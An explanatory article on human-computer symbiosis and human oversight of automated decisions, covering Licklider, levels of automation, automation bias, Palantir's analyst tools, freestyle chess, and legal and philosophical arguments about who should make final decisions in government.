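# Human-computer symbiosis and the final decision in automated governance

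## Licklider's proposal and the terms used today

Human-computer symbiosis is a close partnership in which a person sets the goals and judges the results while a computer does the routine mental work. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed it as the next stage in the use of computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Designers of data-analysis software later adopted the idea and the word.

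A similar pairing of official and machine has since become common in government. Automated governance is the use of computer systems by public bodies to make or shape decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, who gets bail, and where the police patrol. Many laws require a person somewhere in the process, but people disagree about what that person adds. An official may catch the machine's mistakes and bring in facts it lacks, or may simply approve its output. When the official's answer differs from the machine's, someone has to decide which one stands.

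### What Licklider proposed

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larvae live and feed in the tree's ovary. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which depends on the tree for food. Licklider hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other as closely, but he acknowledged that no such pairing existed in 1960.

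His evidence that the pairing would be worthwhile came from a study of his own work. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking and found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent his own time. Record-keeping soon became his main activity, so he settled for less detail. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. For example, he once had to compare six experimental results on how well listeners understand speech against noise. Each experimenter had defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable before he could read off the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose his problems largely by how much clerical work they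 would involve.

The record covers only Licklider himself, who was also making the proposal. He admitted that the sampling was inadequate, and he hoped his pattern was untypical but feared it was not. Even taken at face value, the record shows only that a researcher in 1957 spent most of his working day on preparatory chores that a machine could have done faster. He had no way to observe whether working with the machine would have improved his judgment.

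Licklider wanted a computer that could help while a person was still working out what the problem was, and that could keep pace with events. The computers of his day could do neither. They solved problems that somebody had already formulated in full, and the run stopped if an alternative came up that the programmer had not foreseen. A commander who formulated a problem one day and spent the next with a programmer would receive twenty feet of printed numbers the following week, after the battle had been lost.

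Licklider divided the labour according to what he thought each side did well. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", but they are flexible and can change their plans when new information arrives. Computers are fast and accurate and follow their programs. People therefore set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. The machine searches, calculates, plots, turns hypotheses into models and tests the models against data. When there is enough basis for a formal statistical analysis, it also makes elementary evaluations of possible courses of action. It may also help with diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a secondary role.

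People must also handle very improbable situations when they arise. Each kind is rare enough to ignore on its own, but there are so many kinds that together they occur too often to neglect. People also step in when the program has no routine for a case.

That duty complicates another distinction in the paper. Older machines extended a person, first the arm and then the eye. Licklider observed that by the late 1950s, some large information and control systems had reversed this relation. Their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, and the remaining operators mainly did what the designers had found infeasible to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiosis. But people fill gaps in the program in both arrangements, so the difference must be that only a symbiotic partner also sets the goals and steers the inquiry.

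By that test, a benefits officer who must confirm a finished recommendation is closer to the leftover operator. A legislature has set the goals, and a ministry and its contractors have chosen the criteria, so the officer is left with only the evaluation.

Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he conceded the distant future to them. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Allowing five years to develop symbiosis, Licklider calculated that this left fifteen years to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. People would set the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years". He justified the division of labor only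 by performance, with each side doing what it does better for as long as it does it better. He therefore gave no argument for letting an official make the final decision for other reasons, such as accountability, when the machine is more accurate.

Much of the paper is about engineering problems. A large computer was too fast and too costly to serve one thinker, so many users would have to share its time, perhaps through a network of "thinking centers" that would take over the work of libraries. Memory had to become cheaper, and users had to be able to find things in it by pattern as well as by name. Displays had to let person and machine draw and write on the same surface, but generally available machines offered little better than an electric typewriter. Military commanders, who might have ten minutes for a critical decision and would not learn to type, would need a computer that recognised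 speech.

Licklider suspected that language was the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. Instructions to a computer specify a course, meaning each step and its order, while instructions to a person specify a goal and some criterion for knowing when the job is done. He saw two ways to let people instruct machines by goals. One was to write programs that devise their own procedures for reaching a stated end, and the other was to give the operator ready-made routines to call up by name and string together as needed. A clerk can check a machine that follows listed steps by following the same steps. If the program devised its own procedure, the clerk can inspect the answer or ask for reasons, but has no list to compare it with.

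### Levels of automation

A person and a computer can share a decision in many ways that fall between full partnership and full automation, and engineers have a scale for them. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) laid out the design options as ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were beyond the technology of the time, and according to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the two engineers wanted some of the benefits of autonomy without needing all of it. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts, ignoring the person. Most later writers use a shorter wording of the list from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

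A hypothetical case illustrates the differences along the scale. A woman applies for housing benefit, and the agency's system calculates from tax records that her income is too high.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens to the claim | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse"; the officer decides and enters a decision | The woman waits |
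| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once a person approves | The refusal letter is ready and goes out when the officer clicks "approve" | The woman waits |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed time unless a person vetoes | The refusal letter sits in a queue for 48 hours, then goes out | The woman receives a refusal |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to any person | The refusal letter goes out at once | No officer has a part in the decision |

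Level 4 is decision support, in which the system gives a score or a recommendation and leaves the formal decision to a person. Levels 4 and 5 keep a human in the loop, which means no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. Level 6 puts a human on the loop, which means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The reviewer is the person who can accept or change the output, at any level.

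The last column matters most to the claimant. An overworked officer produces a backlog at level 5 but refusals at level 6. Levels 4 and 5 can look identical in the file, since both end with an officer's name under the decision, but they require different amounts of effort. At level 4 the officer has to enter something whether or not they agree, while at level 5 agreeing takes one click and disagreeing probably means writing a new letter.

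The scale does not distinguish between the kinds of work being automated. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed separate levels for four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the housing case, the system may fetch the tax records and calculate the income without supervision, while the officer still makes the decision, using facts the system selected. Johnson and colleagues make a similar argument against the idea that the levels run neatly from low to high. If one party filters the options and the other cannot independently find out what they were, it is unclear whether the party who makes the final choice holds more power.

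The short list dropped much of the original table. That table filled three pages, with one column for the person's functions, another for the computer's, and arrows between them, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". A benefit claim contains many such steps, from identity and household to income and the date of the first payment, and each can be automated at a different level. Describing a whole agency as running "at level 5" is therefore imprecise. Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the descriptions.

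Performance also does not change in a regular way along the scale. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a 1999 experiment on a dynamic control task in which people and system together did significantly worse when they generated the options jointly than when either generated them alone. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work on human factors in complex plants, agree with a fellow researcher that models of this type may fail to describe what operators do, and they find this mismatch frustrating. The levels are useful for describing who acts and who can stop the action, but they are a weak guide to performance.

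### Bainbridge's paradox

At the upper levels the person's main work is watching. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked whether people can do this. She wrote about control rooms in the process industries, with examples from the flight deck. Designers there, she wrote, tended to see the operator as unreliable and tried to remove him, so they left him only what they could not think how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support. These tasks are essentially monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Her account describes Licklider's humanly extended machine from the operator's point of view.

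The problem with monitoring is partly logical. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If designers can specify a decision fully, a computer will make it faster than a person, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, so the person cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can judge only in general terms whether the output looks acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no better standard to judge by, and when the two disagree nobody can say which to believe. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

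She also cited vigilance studies going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

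Taking over is no easier, because manual skill decays without use, and so does the knowledge people build only by acting and seeing the result. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A monitor who has to take over suddenly lacks that feel, and he does so when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Her final irony is therefore that the most reliable systems, which need intervention least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

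This is a serious problem for Licklider's decision to give the very rare situations to people. He was right that somebody must handle them, but a person who handles nothing else gets no practice. Bainbridge agreed with other writers that it was no longer enough to give people and machines the tasks that each does best, because this ignores how the two work together and how the operator stays competent. Licklider largely divided labour in this way, although he expected that in many operations the human and machine contributions would blend until nobody could separate them.

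Only part of Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applies to a benefits office. The half-hour limit comes from watching a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas a caseworker with a stack of files has plenty to do. The point about skill applies better, because an officer who has confirmed the system's income calculations for five years may no longer be able to do one. The logical point is strong when the officer and the machine have the same information, but often they do not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, applies Bainbridge's passage to present-day systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The report also mentions welfare claims that fit no predefined criteria, such as those of people whose hardship nobody has documented. An officer who telephones the claimant may learn of that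 hardship, and checking the machine's answer is then no longer impossible, because she has information the machine lacks.

Checking a computer's decisions properly also has drawbacks. Bainbridge wrote that if a person must follow the decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where a better technical method exists. She also reported a study in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

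### Overrides, automation bias and rubber-stamping

An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's output. If the officer grants the housing claim that the system marked for refusal, she has overridden the system, whether or not she was right. A count of overrides is therefore a count of disagreements, and working out how many of them corrected errors requires a separate way to establish which decisions were right.

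Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. An officer shows it if she follows the system and refuses a claim even though a payslip in the file proves a lower income than the system shows. She also shows it if she never opens the file because she assumes the calculation is sound. According to the EDPS, trust in the system's apparent expertise strengthens this tendency, above all where the data are so specialised that reviewers feel unqualified to object. The EDPS reasons that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such cases.

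Rubber-stamping is formal approval by a person who has not judged the case and whose presence does not change the outcome. Both conditions are necessary. An officer who studies every file and agrees every time also changes no outcome, but she is not rubber-stamping, because she has judged the cases. If the system was right in all of them, she was right to agree. A long run of approvals is therefore ambiguous until someone finds out what the reviewer did and how good the system was.

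Rubber-stamping can occur without automation bias. A reviewer may distrust the machine and still approve its recommendations because she has only a minute per case or because her manager dislikes overrides. The EDPS also cites fear of the consequences if she departs from a recommendation that later proves correct. Training in the system's weaknesses might help a reviewer who trusts it too much, but it will do little for one who already knows that a refusal is wrong and has no authority to stop it.

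Data protection law has its own tests for when a person's involvement counts. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, and uses a working definition in which oversight is meaningful if it is active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. This standard is demanding, because an officer who reads every file and thinks hard about it would still fail if the system was right in most of the cases where she overrode it.

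## Data-analysis software built around a human analyst

Some companies that make software for searching and combining large data sets try to involve a person from the start, unlike systems in which a benefits officer only confirms a finished recommendation. For their designers, symbiosis means that an analyst chooses what to investigate and decides what the findings mean, while the machine retrieves, combines and visualizes the records fast enough to keep up with her. The best-known maker is the American company Palantir Technologies. *Programming Insight* (Udekwu, 2017), a doctoral dissertation based on the company's talks, patents and demonstration videos, lists the CIA, the New York and Los Angeles police and the US immigration authorities among Palantir's customers.

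### Fraud at PayPal

By Palantir's account, its founders learned the approach at the online payment company PayPal, which struggled with fraud in its early years. According to the trade publication BigDATAwire, which drew on a 2006 book about the company, fraud losses at one stage were 1.2 per cent of the value of all transactions, and $2,300 an hour. PayPal first responded with a program called Igor, which searched for suspicious behaviour and prompted employees to shut accounts. According to Boing Boing's *Terrific overview of PayPal* (2001), early versions prompted employees to shut out many legitimate users, who could not send or receive money or reach customer service, so they complained to the Better Business Bureau. PayPal narrowed Igor to the most suspicious patterns and staffed a call centre in Omaha with more than 400 people.

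Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, described the later part of the story in MIT Technology Review's *Software That Augments Human Thinking* (2014). He said PayPal's automatic system caught 80 per cent of the fraud, "the dumb fraud", but could not catch the most sophisticated criminals. PayPal therefore built tools that let analysts search the data for the other 20 per cent based on their own suspicions, without waiting for the system to flag anything.

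The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Sankar did not say whether it refers to cases or dollars, and at best it is a share of the fraud that PayPal eventually discovered, since undetected fraud cannot be counted. He also did not say how much of the remaining fifth the analysts caught, or how many false alarms there were, although false alarms had caused the trouble with Igor.

In 2004 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, paid for a prototype to apply the method in other fields. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, writes that "man-machine symbiosis" was already central to his talks with recruits in 2003. The company's engineers cited Licklider, and Sankar described their goal as "human-computer symbiosis".

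Ari Gesher, a Palantir engineer, argued that automated decisions based on past data work well until the adversary changes. Criminals who work out a rule fitted to last year's fraud will behave differently. This is a good reason to employ somebody who can form a new suspicion, but it does not establish that an analyst will spot the new fraud sooner than a model that engineers retrain every week. PayPal itself kept automating, and American Banker's *How PayPal is taking a chance on AI to fight fraud* describes an artificial intelligence engine it built to separate false alarms from true fraud, working alongside its human analysts. PayPal handled 4.9 billion payments in 2015, far more than any staff could review, so the fifth that Sankar assigned to people was never a fixed share.

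### An investigation, step by step

At one of its conferences in 2013, Palantir showed what such an analyst does. An official of the US Department of Homeland Security introduced the case, a human-trafficking inquiry in New York, and a Palantir engineer worked through it on screen. The engineer said the steps followed a real case but the data were invented to protect privacy. Udekwu describes the session in detail.

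The analysis began with an alert from a bank and a spreadsheet of transactions. The engineer said that common threads are hard to find in rows and columns, and loaded the sheet into the software, which showed each sender and recipient as an icon and each payment as a line between two icons. An animation sent a red dot along each line, with larger dots for larger sums. No program had marked the pattern as odd when the engineer looked at the picture and remarked that "money generally doesn't flow in such structured and organized ways".

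The engineer then searched the agency's databases for the same names and addresses, and asked for everything linked to the matches. Next, the engineer dragged one person's entry onto a map and searched the surrounding streets for tip-line reports that suggested trafficking. The next step was a subpoena for the records of a mobile phone linked to a woman the demonstration called Irma Mendez. A colleague's work on those records went onto the same graph. Two of the numbers belonged to people already on it, and the calls took place on Mondays between 10 and 11 a.m. The engineer inferred from this that two women might be victims reporting to their handlers.

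Real inquiries usually include wrong turns, but the demonstration had none. The analyst might, for example, consider an innocent explanation, that the women clean offices for an employer who pays them by bank transfer and phones them every Monday with the week's addresses. To test it, she could look for a registered cleaning firm and for wages in the tax records. If she found both, she would drop the trafficking hypothesis. The graph that prompted the suspicion cannot confirm it, because it would show the same regular payments and Monday calls under either explanation.

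Lonsdale says that Palantir's databases made new kinds of audit trail possible, partly for "watching the watchers". To be useful to a supervisor or a defence lawyer, a trail would record not just the links left in the graph but also that the analyst looked for an employer, what she found, and which icons she deleted before anyone else saw the graph.

### The alert queue

An analyst with search tools chooses the case, or at least the direction of the inquiry, and the software gives her no recommendation to approve. PayPal's Igor instead used an alert queue, in which the software picks each case and a person decides it, usually by choosing between "fraud" and "not fraud", before the next one appears. The PayPal employee did not ask why a customer was on the screen and had no part in deciding who should be.

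The two arrangements therefore fail in different ways. A tired employee with a long queue may approve cases without examining them. An analyst with a search tool has no such queue, but she can convince herself that a pattern is meaningful when it isn't, because a large enough collection of records will contain links between almost any two people. The queue is also easier to check, because it produces a list of cases and decisions that a manager can sample to find out how many were right. An open-ended search produces no list of the leads the analyst never considered.

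In practice an agency often needs both. The trafficking inquiry started from a bank's alert, so someone outside the agency, or a program, had already selected these customers before the analyst made any choices of her own.

### Choices made before the analyst looks

Engineers and managers decide which databases to load before the analyst types her first query. The graph shows more links for people who have had previous contact with the police than for people who have not, regardless of what either has done. It does not show cash payments.

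The system then has to match records. When a bank and an agency hold similar names and addresses, it needs a rule for treating them as one person. A loose rule will merge two women who share a name and attribute one's phone calls to the other, while a strict rule will split one woman into two people and hide the connection between her records. The icons the analyst sees don't show either error.

Palantir and its customers also decide what kinds of thing the icons can stand for. The company's product for governments sorts records into entities, events and documents, and each customer defines its own types within these. The engineer in the demonstration called this modelling data "the way human beings think about the world". Udekwu disagrees, and argues that the categories come from what the organisation fears, including malicious insiders and whistleblowers. The objection matters in practice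 for one commercial use of Palantir's software. MIT Technology Review describes a bank that used it to find rogue employees by combining door-badge records with their activity on the company network. An employee who copies files to sell them and one who copies them to report a crime may leave identical records, and a label such as "insider threat" favours one explanation before the analyst has examined either.

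The order and display of results also affect what the analyst notices. If a search returns four hundred people, she will probably open the first twenty. In the trafficking case, the moving dots drew attention to large payments, though a careful criminal might prefer small ones. The engineer jokingly called the animation "the hypnotics". Johnson and colleagues doubted that the party with the final choice holds the most power when another party has filtered the options, and that doubt applies even to software that makes no recommendations.

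A language model can take over still more of the preparation. The analyst asks in ordinary words who is paying the two women, and the model picks the databases, writes the searches and summarises the results. She is giving the machine a goal, as Licklider hoped people would. But unless the product shows her the searches, she cannot tell which ones the model left out. Her job then becomes more like a reviewer's, because she is judging an answer she did not assemble.

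### Neo-symbiosis and the supertool

Others besides Palantir also revived Licklider's ideas. IBM's director of research strategy told MIT Technology Review that they had helped shape the company's work on "cognitive computing". In *Neo-Symbiosis*, Griffith and Greitzer (2007) proposed an updated version under that name. They objected that "symbiosis" implies two equal partners, and held that the human must be in the "superordinate position", meaning above the machine.

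The argument for neo-symbiosis is that people must stay in charge whether or not computers have permanent limits. If the limits exist, people are needed to work around them, and if they don't, people must stay in charge for their own survival. Licklider had already given people the work of setting goals and evaluating results, so the division of work hardly changes. But he expected the arrangement to end when machines became good enough, while neo-symbiosis has no end date. The survival argument also no longer depends on performance, because it would keep a person in charge of a machine that makes better decisions.

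Griffith and Greitzer divided the work between people and computers using psychology's distinction between fast intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning. They thought people should keep the intuitive tasks, such as recognising what is in an image, because computers had been unsuccessful at them. The computer should make slow reasoning less tedious and help people catch errors in their intuition, for example by raising alternative hypotheses or revising estimates of probability. Computers now recognise many kinds of image very well, so the claim about images is out of date. Griffith and Greitzer described their own examples as nascent.

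They wanted the partnership to perform better than either the human or the computer alone. This standard, called synergy, is higher than augmentation, which only requires that a person do better with the machine than without it. A mediocre analyst who copies everything from an excellent program achieves augmentation but not synergy, because she does better than she would alone but no better than the program.

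Others have debated whether the machine should be a partner at all. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces one line of thought from Licklider, who compared working with a computer to thinking with a colleague, and another from the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described computers as part of a system for raising human ability. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who is on Engelbart's side, asks designers to build "supertools" and stop portraying machines as teammates. He also rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the exposure and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer still decides what the picture will be. Palantir markets its software with Licklider's word "symbiosis", but by Shneiderman's distinction it is a supertool, because its makers want it to help people investigate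 hypotheses and do not present it as a colleague that forms its own.

### Freestyle chess

Designers who want to show that a person and a machine together can beat a better machine usually cite chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, tried the combination in León in 1998, in a match against Veselin Topalov where each player could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With the computers they drew 3–3, because the machine had removed his advantage in calculation.

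In 2005, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, famously won a "freestyle" chess tournament on the website Playchess that allowed any kind of help. They played under the name ZackS and used three ordinary computers. Their American ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, about a thousand points below some of the grandmasters they outlasted. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the score of the final as 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a strong colleague.

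The pair explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually settled on three candidate moves or fewer, drawn from their own experience or from agreement among the chess programs (engines). Each man then explored different continuations, and when one of them found something strong, they compared how two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, evaluated it. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. Stephen had also tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games. At move 23 of that game, they overrode the first choice of nearly every engine because they saw that another move would force Dobrov to misplace his queen before he could advance his pawns. They won, though it is unknown whether the engines' move would also have won.

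Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. Palantir's speakers made this lesson central to their design philosophy, and War on the Rocks' *Weak Human, Strong Force* (2022) applied it to military AI. Some retellings exaggerated the story. MIT Technology Review gave the first prize as $20,000 instead of $10,000. Palantir's speakers said that ZackS defeated Hydra, a computer built specially for chess, but ChessBase described no game between the two and reported only that ZackS did better than the Hydra machines in the tournament.

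The result itself is weak evidence. Three of the four games in the final were draws, so one game decided the match. Kasparov attributes the win to a "better process", but nobody had the same amateurs play again with a worse one. Their opening preparation may have mattered as much as how they consulted the engines.

University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. It used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half when ranked by the average size of their errors. So human help made the best move more common without making mistakes smaller overall. However, Stockfish rarely spent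 more than twenty seconds on a move, far less time than the players had.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) interprets the same tournaments more favourably, as wins for human-machine teams over the best humans and the best machines. Shoresh also simulated such teams by combining Maia, which imitates human players, with the much stronger engine Leela, and found a high potential for synergy "in principle". Achieving that synergy requires knowing when to trust the weaker partner, and a real player who is weaker than the engine may have no way to know.

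Engines have improved enormously since 2008, and most of the recent testimony comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and use engines openly. Jon Edwards, who won the correspondence world championship, denied in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that the best computers had simply prevailed. He called his new ideas and long-term manoeuvres "human inspired and directed", with computers checking them. His opponents had engines too, so his title shows that he was better than other assisted players, but not that he was better than an engine alone. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he acknowledges that the powerful new engines have changed everything. Top correspondence games now end overwhelmingly in draws, so hardly any results could reveal a human contribution.

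*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes that strong engines replaced human skill and created demand for new skill. Chess ability now predicts less about who wins, while the ability to select, configure and tune engines matters more. If so, people still contribute, but mostly before the game starts. There is no good evidence that people improve on a current engine's play by overruling it during a game.

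### Success stories without a comparison

Kasparov pointed out that chess players can both see everything on the board, whereas in poker cards are hidden and people bluff. An investigator is closer to the poker player, because the records are incomplete and some of the people in them are hiding things. A chess game also ends with a final score, while an investigator's wrong suspicion may never come to light.

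Palantir claims success in this kind of work. Lonsdale writes that the software let counter-terrorism experts and special forces "neutralize thousands of adversaries" and prevent dozens of attacks, and that the thesis of augmenting people has "proven itself out hundreds of times". MIT Technology Review judged that the approach "seems to be working" and cited the company's 1,200 employees and an estimated $450 million in revenue for 2013. Revenue shows only that organisations bought the product. The prevented attacks may be real successes, but nobody reports, for comparison, how many attacks similar analysts prevented with older tools or how many an automatic detector would have found.

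Palantir's speakers offered one comparison, which was about speed. They said that testing alternative versions of a stock-market index took about five minutes on their platform and three days on others then used on Wall Street. They attributed the difference to low "friction", meaning the effort lost between person and machine. Their formula for analytical capability included friction alongside human ability and computing power. Udekwu objects that a single number for friction leaves out differences of quality, because the machine also shapes how a problem appears and which solutions are permissible. For example, two equally fast systems could lead the same analyst to different suspects.

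A proper test would compare analysts using the new software, analysts using their old tools, and an automatic detector working alone, all on the same cases with known answers. It would count both the offenders found and the innocent people drawn into each inquiry. Success stories omit the innocent people, but a government office that adopts the software will be accountable to them.

The same speakers had a better example in Foldit, a computer game in which players twist proteins into shape. In 2010 its designers at the University of Washington reported that players had found shapes as good as, or significantly better than, those found by the best algorithms. The comparison was sound because players and algorithms had worked on the same problems under the same scoring rule, but it covered only the algorithms available in 2010. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many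 proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement, without any players.

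## Arguments over who should make the final decision

Making the "final decision" can mean signing it to give it legal force, making the judgement that determines the outcome, or answering for the decision if it is wrong. Licklider did all three when he worked on his own research problems, but in a government office different people can do them.

Suppose the woman who applied for housing benefit works in a warehouse and was paid a lot of overtime in December. Two years earlier, a programmer at the agency's contractor wrote a formula that estimates yearly income by multiplying the latest month's pay by twelve. The system finds her over the income limit, and an officer with ninety files to clear that day approves the refusal. The programmer's formula determined the outcome, because anyone with the same December pay would also have been refused. If the woman appeals, the agency has to defend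 the refusal before a tribunal, and the officer and the programmer may never hear about it.

A law that requires a human decision may ensure only that a person signs off on the outcome. Most arguments on both sides are about whose judgement should determine that outcome, and a few are only about who should be accountable for it.

### Discretion and being heard

Legislators cannot foresee every case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the resulting dilemma for the social workers, police officers and judges who apply public policy to individuals. They must treat everyone alike by following rules, but they must also respond to each person's circumstances. An algorithm applies rules set in advance, so it can only do the first. For example, a claimant may be over the income limit only because a former employer has paid her three years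 of overdue wages, which she owes to her creditors. If the people who wrote the limit did not consider back pay, an officer with discretion can make an exception.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automation can change the decision itself by relying too much on what can be expressed in numbers. They think decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and may never be able to. But they say people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. Their argument therefore supports leaving some decisions entirely to people, but gives little support for having an officer check finished recommendations.

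The main objection to discretion is that it also lets officials act on prejudice. An officer may make the back-pay exception only for claimants she likes, and Green cites evidence that US judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An agency could instead write the exception into the rules, so that it applies to everyone with back pay. That works for recurring problems, but it comes too late for the first claimant affected, and somebody has to notice her problem before the agency can write the rule.

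Claimants also want to be heard. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, distinguishes a claimant who has evidence that the decision is inaccurate from one who accepts the facts and asks for an exception. Even when a decision is automated, a website can let a claimant upload a payslip, and a language model can read her letter and change its recommendation. Many human decisions involve no hearing at all. The need to submit evidence is therefore an argument for a better procedure more than for a human decision-maker. Exceptions are harder to automate, because someone must have the authority to depart from the rule, but a sympathetic officer without that authority cannot grant one either.

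In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same judgement themselves. This argument for human judgement would hold even if a machine responded perfectly to reasons. A judge who fines a driver for speeding could also be caught speeding, but a computer could not. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell connects this argument to the rule of law and observes that authoritarian legal systems are among the most enthusiastic about automatic judgements of guilt or "trustworthiness".

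Many human decision-makers fail this test too. An immigration officer who orders a deportation is normally a citizen, whom the state cannot deport. A benefits officer comes closer to passing, since she could lose her job and need help with the rent. The argument also applies only if her judgement determines the outcome. It does not apply if she rubber-stamps refusals, even though she could become a claimant herself.

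### Algocracy and legitimacy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher makes a broader argument about democracy. He uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He is concerned about legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people.

Some philosophers judge legitimacy by results and others by procedure. Danaher thinks both matter. If only results counted, an inquiry could mistreat its witnesses as long as this produced more accurate verdicts. If only procedure counted, a process could be legitimate even though it clearly led to bad consequences, simply because it treated people with respect. He then argues as follows:

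1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and understanding.
3. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

The model for this argument is David Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if some group reliably made better decisions, its rule would lack legitimacy unless it could be justified to everyone else by reasons they can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms are more likely than experts to fail this condition. He compares algorithms to the system Amazon uses to stock some warehouses, which puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the computer.

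Danaher thinks that respect for people as equals requires letting them examine and challenge the factors a system uses, though not every technical detail. He rejects the objection that a general understanding should be enough, and that taxpayers, for example, might only need to know that a system selects likely tax evaders for audit. Governments and companies often keep the factors a system uses secret. Even without secrecy, programmers may be unable to explain a rule that a machine has learned from data, and they usually build new programs on older ones written by other teams.

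Huq replies that human minds are opaque too, so transparency does not distinguish people from machines. An officer can write down a respectable reason that was not her real one. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects instead that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of officials' obligations. A claimant who cannot find out why the agency refused her cannot prepare an appeal. If that is the real wrong, the agency could correct it by disclosing the grounds for each refusal, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

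Danaher's argument is strongest against systems that nobody can interpret. It is much weaker against the formula in the housing case, because "latest month's pay times twelve" is easier to understand and challenge than an officer's general impression. Adding an officer to an opaque system doesn't make it easier to understand either, and Danaher himself says people in the loop may be ill-equipped to second-guess such a system. He doesn't want to dismantle algocracy, because it has benefits such as helping understaffed tax agencies find evasion and possibly reducing unconscious bias. He thinks governments will have to weigh these benefits against the loss of participation, and he is pessimistic about keeping both the benefits and participation.

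### Consistency, accuracy and correction

A computer applies the same formula to every file, whereas two officers may disagree about whether a claimant's boyfriend belongs to her household, so her benefit can depend on which of them opens the file. But a mistake in the formula can harm more people than a mistake by one officer, which affects only the claimants on her own list. The formula in the housing case can harm anyone whose latest month's pay was unusually high.

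Defenders of automation can answer that a written rule is easier to test and correct. The agency can run the formula on ten thousand old files with known answers before using it on anyone. Once someone finds the overtime problem, a single change fixes it in all later decisions, whereas retraining several hundred officers would take months. Huq concludes that the law should encourage better machines instead of replacing them with people. But correcting the formula does not help people already refused unless the agency reopens their files. The problem may also go unnoticed for a long time, since an agency seldom learns that a refusal was wrong unless the claimant complains.

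Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision:

- accuracy across the whole population;
- the claimant's interest in taking part and giving reasons;
- the quality of the state's reasoning about her as an individual;
- the wider effects on society.

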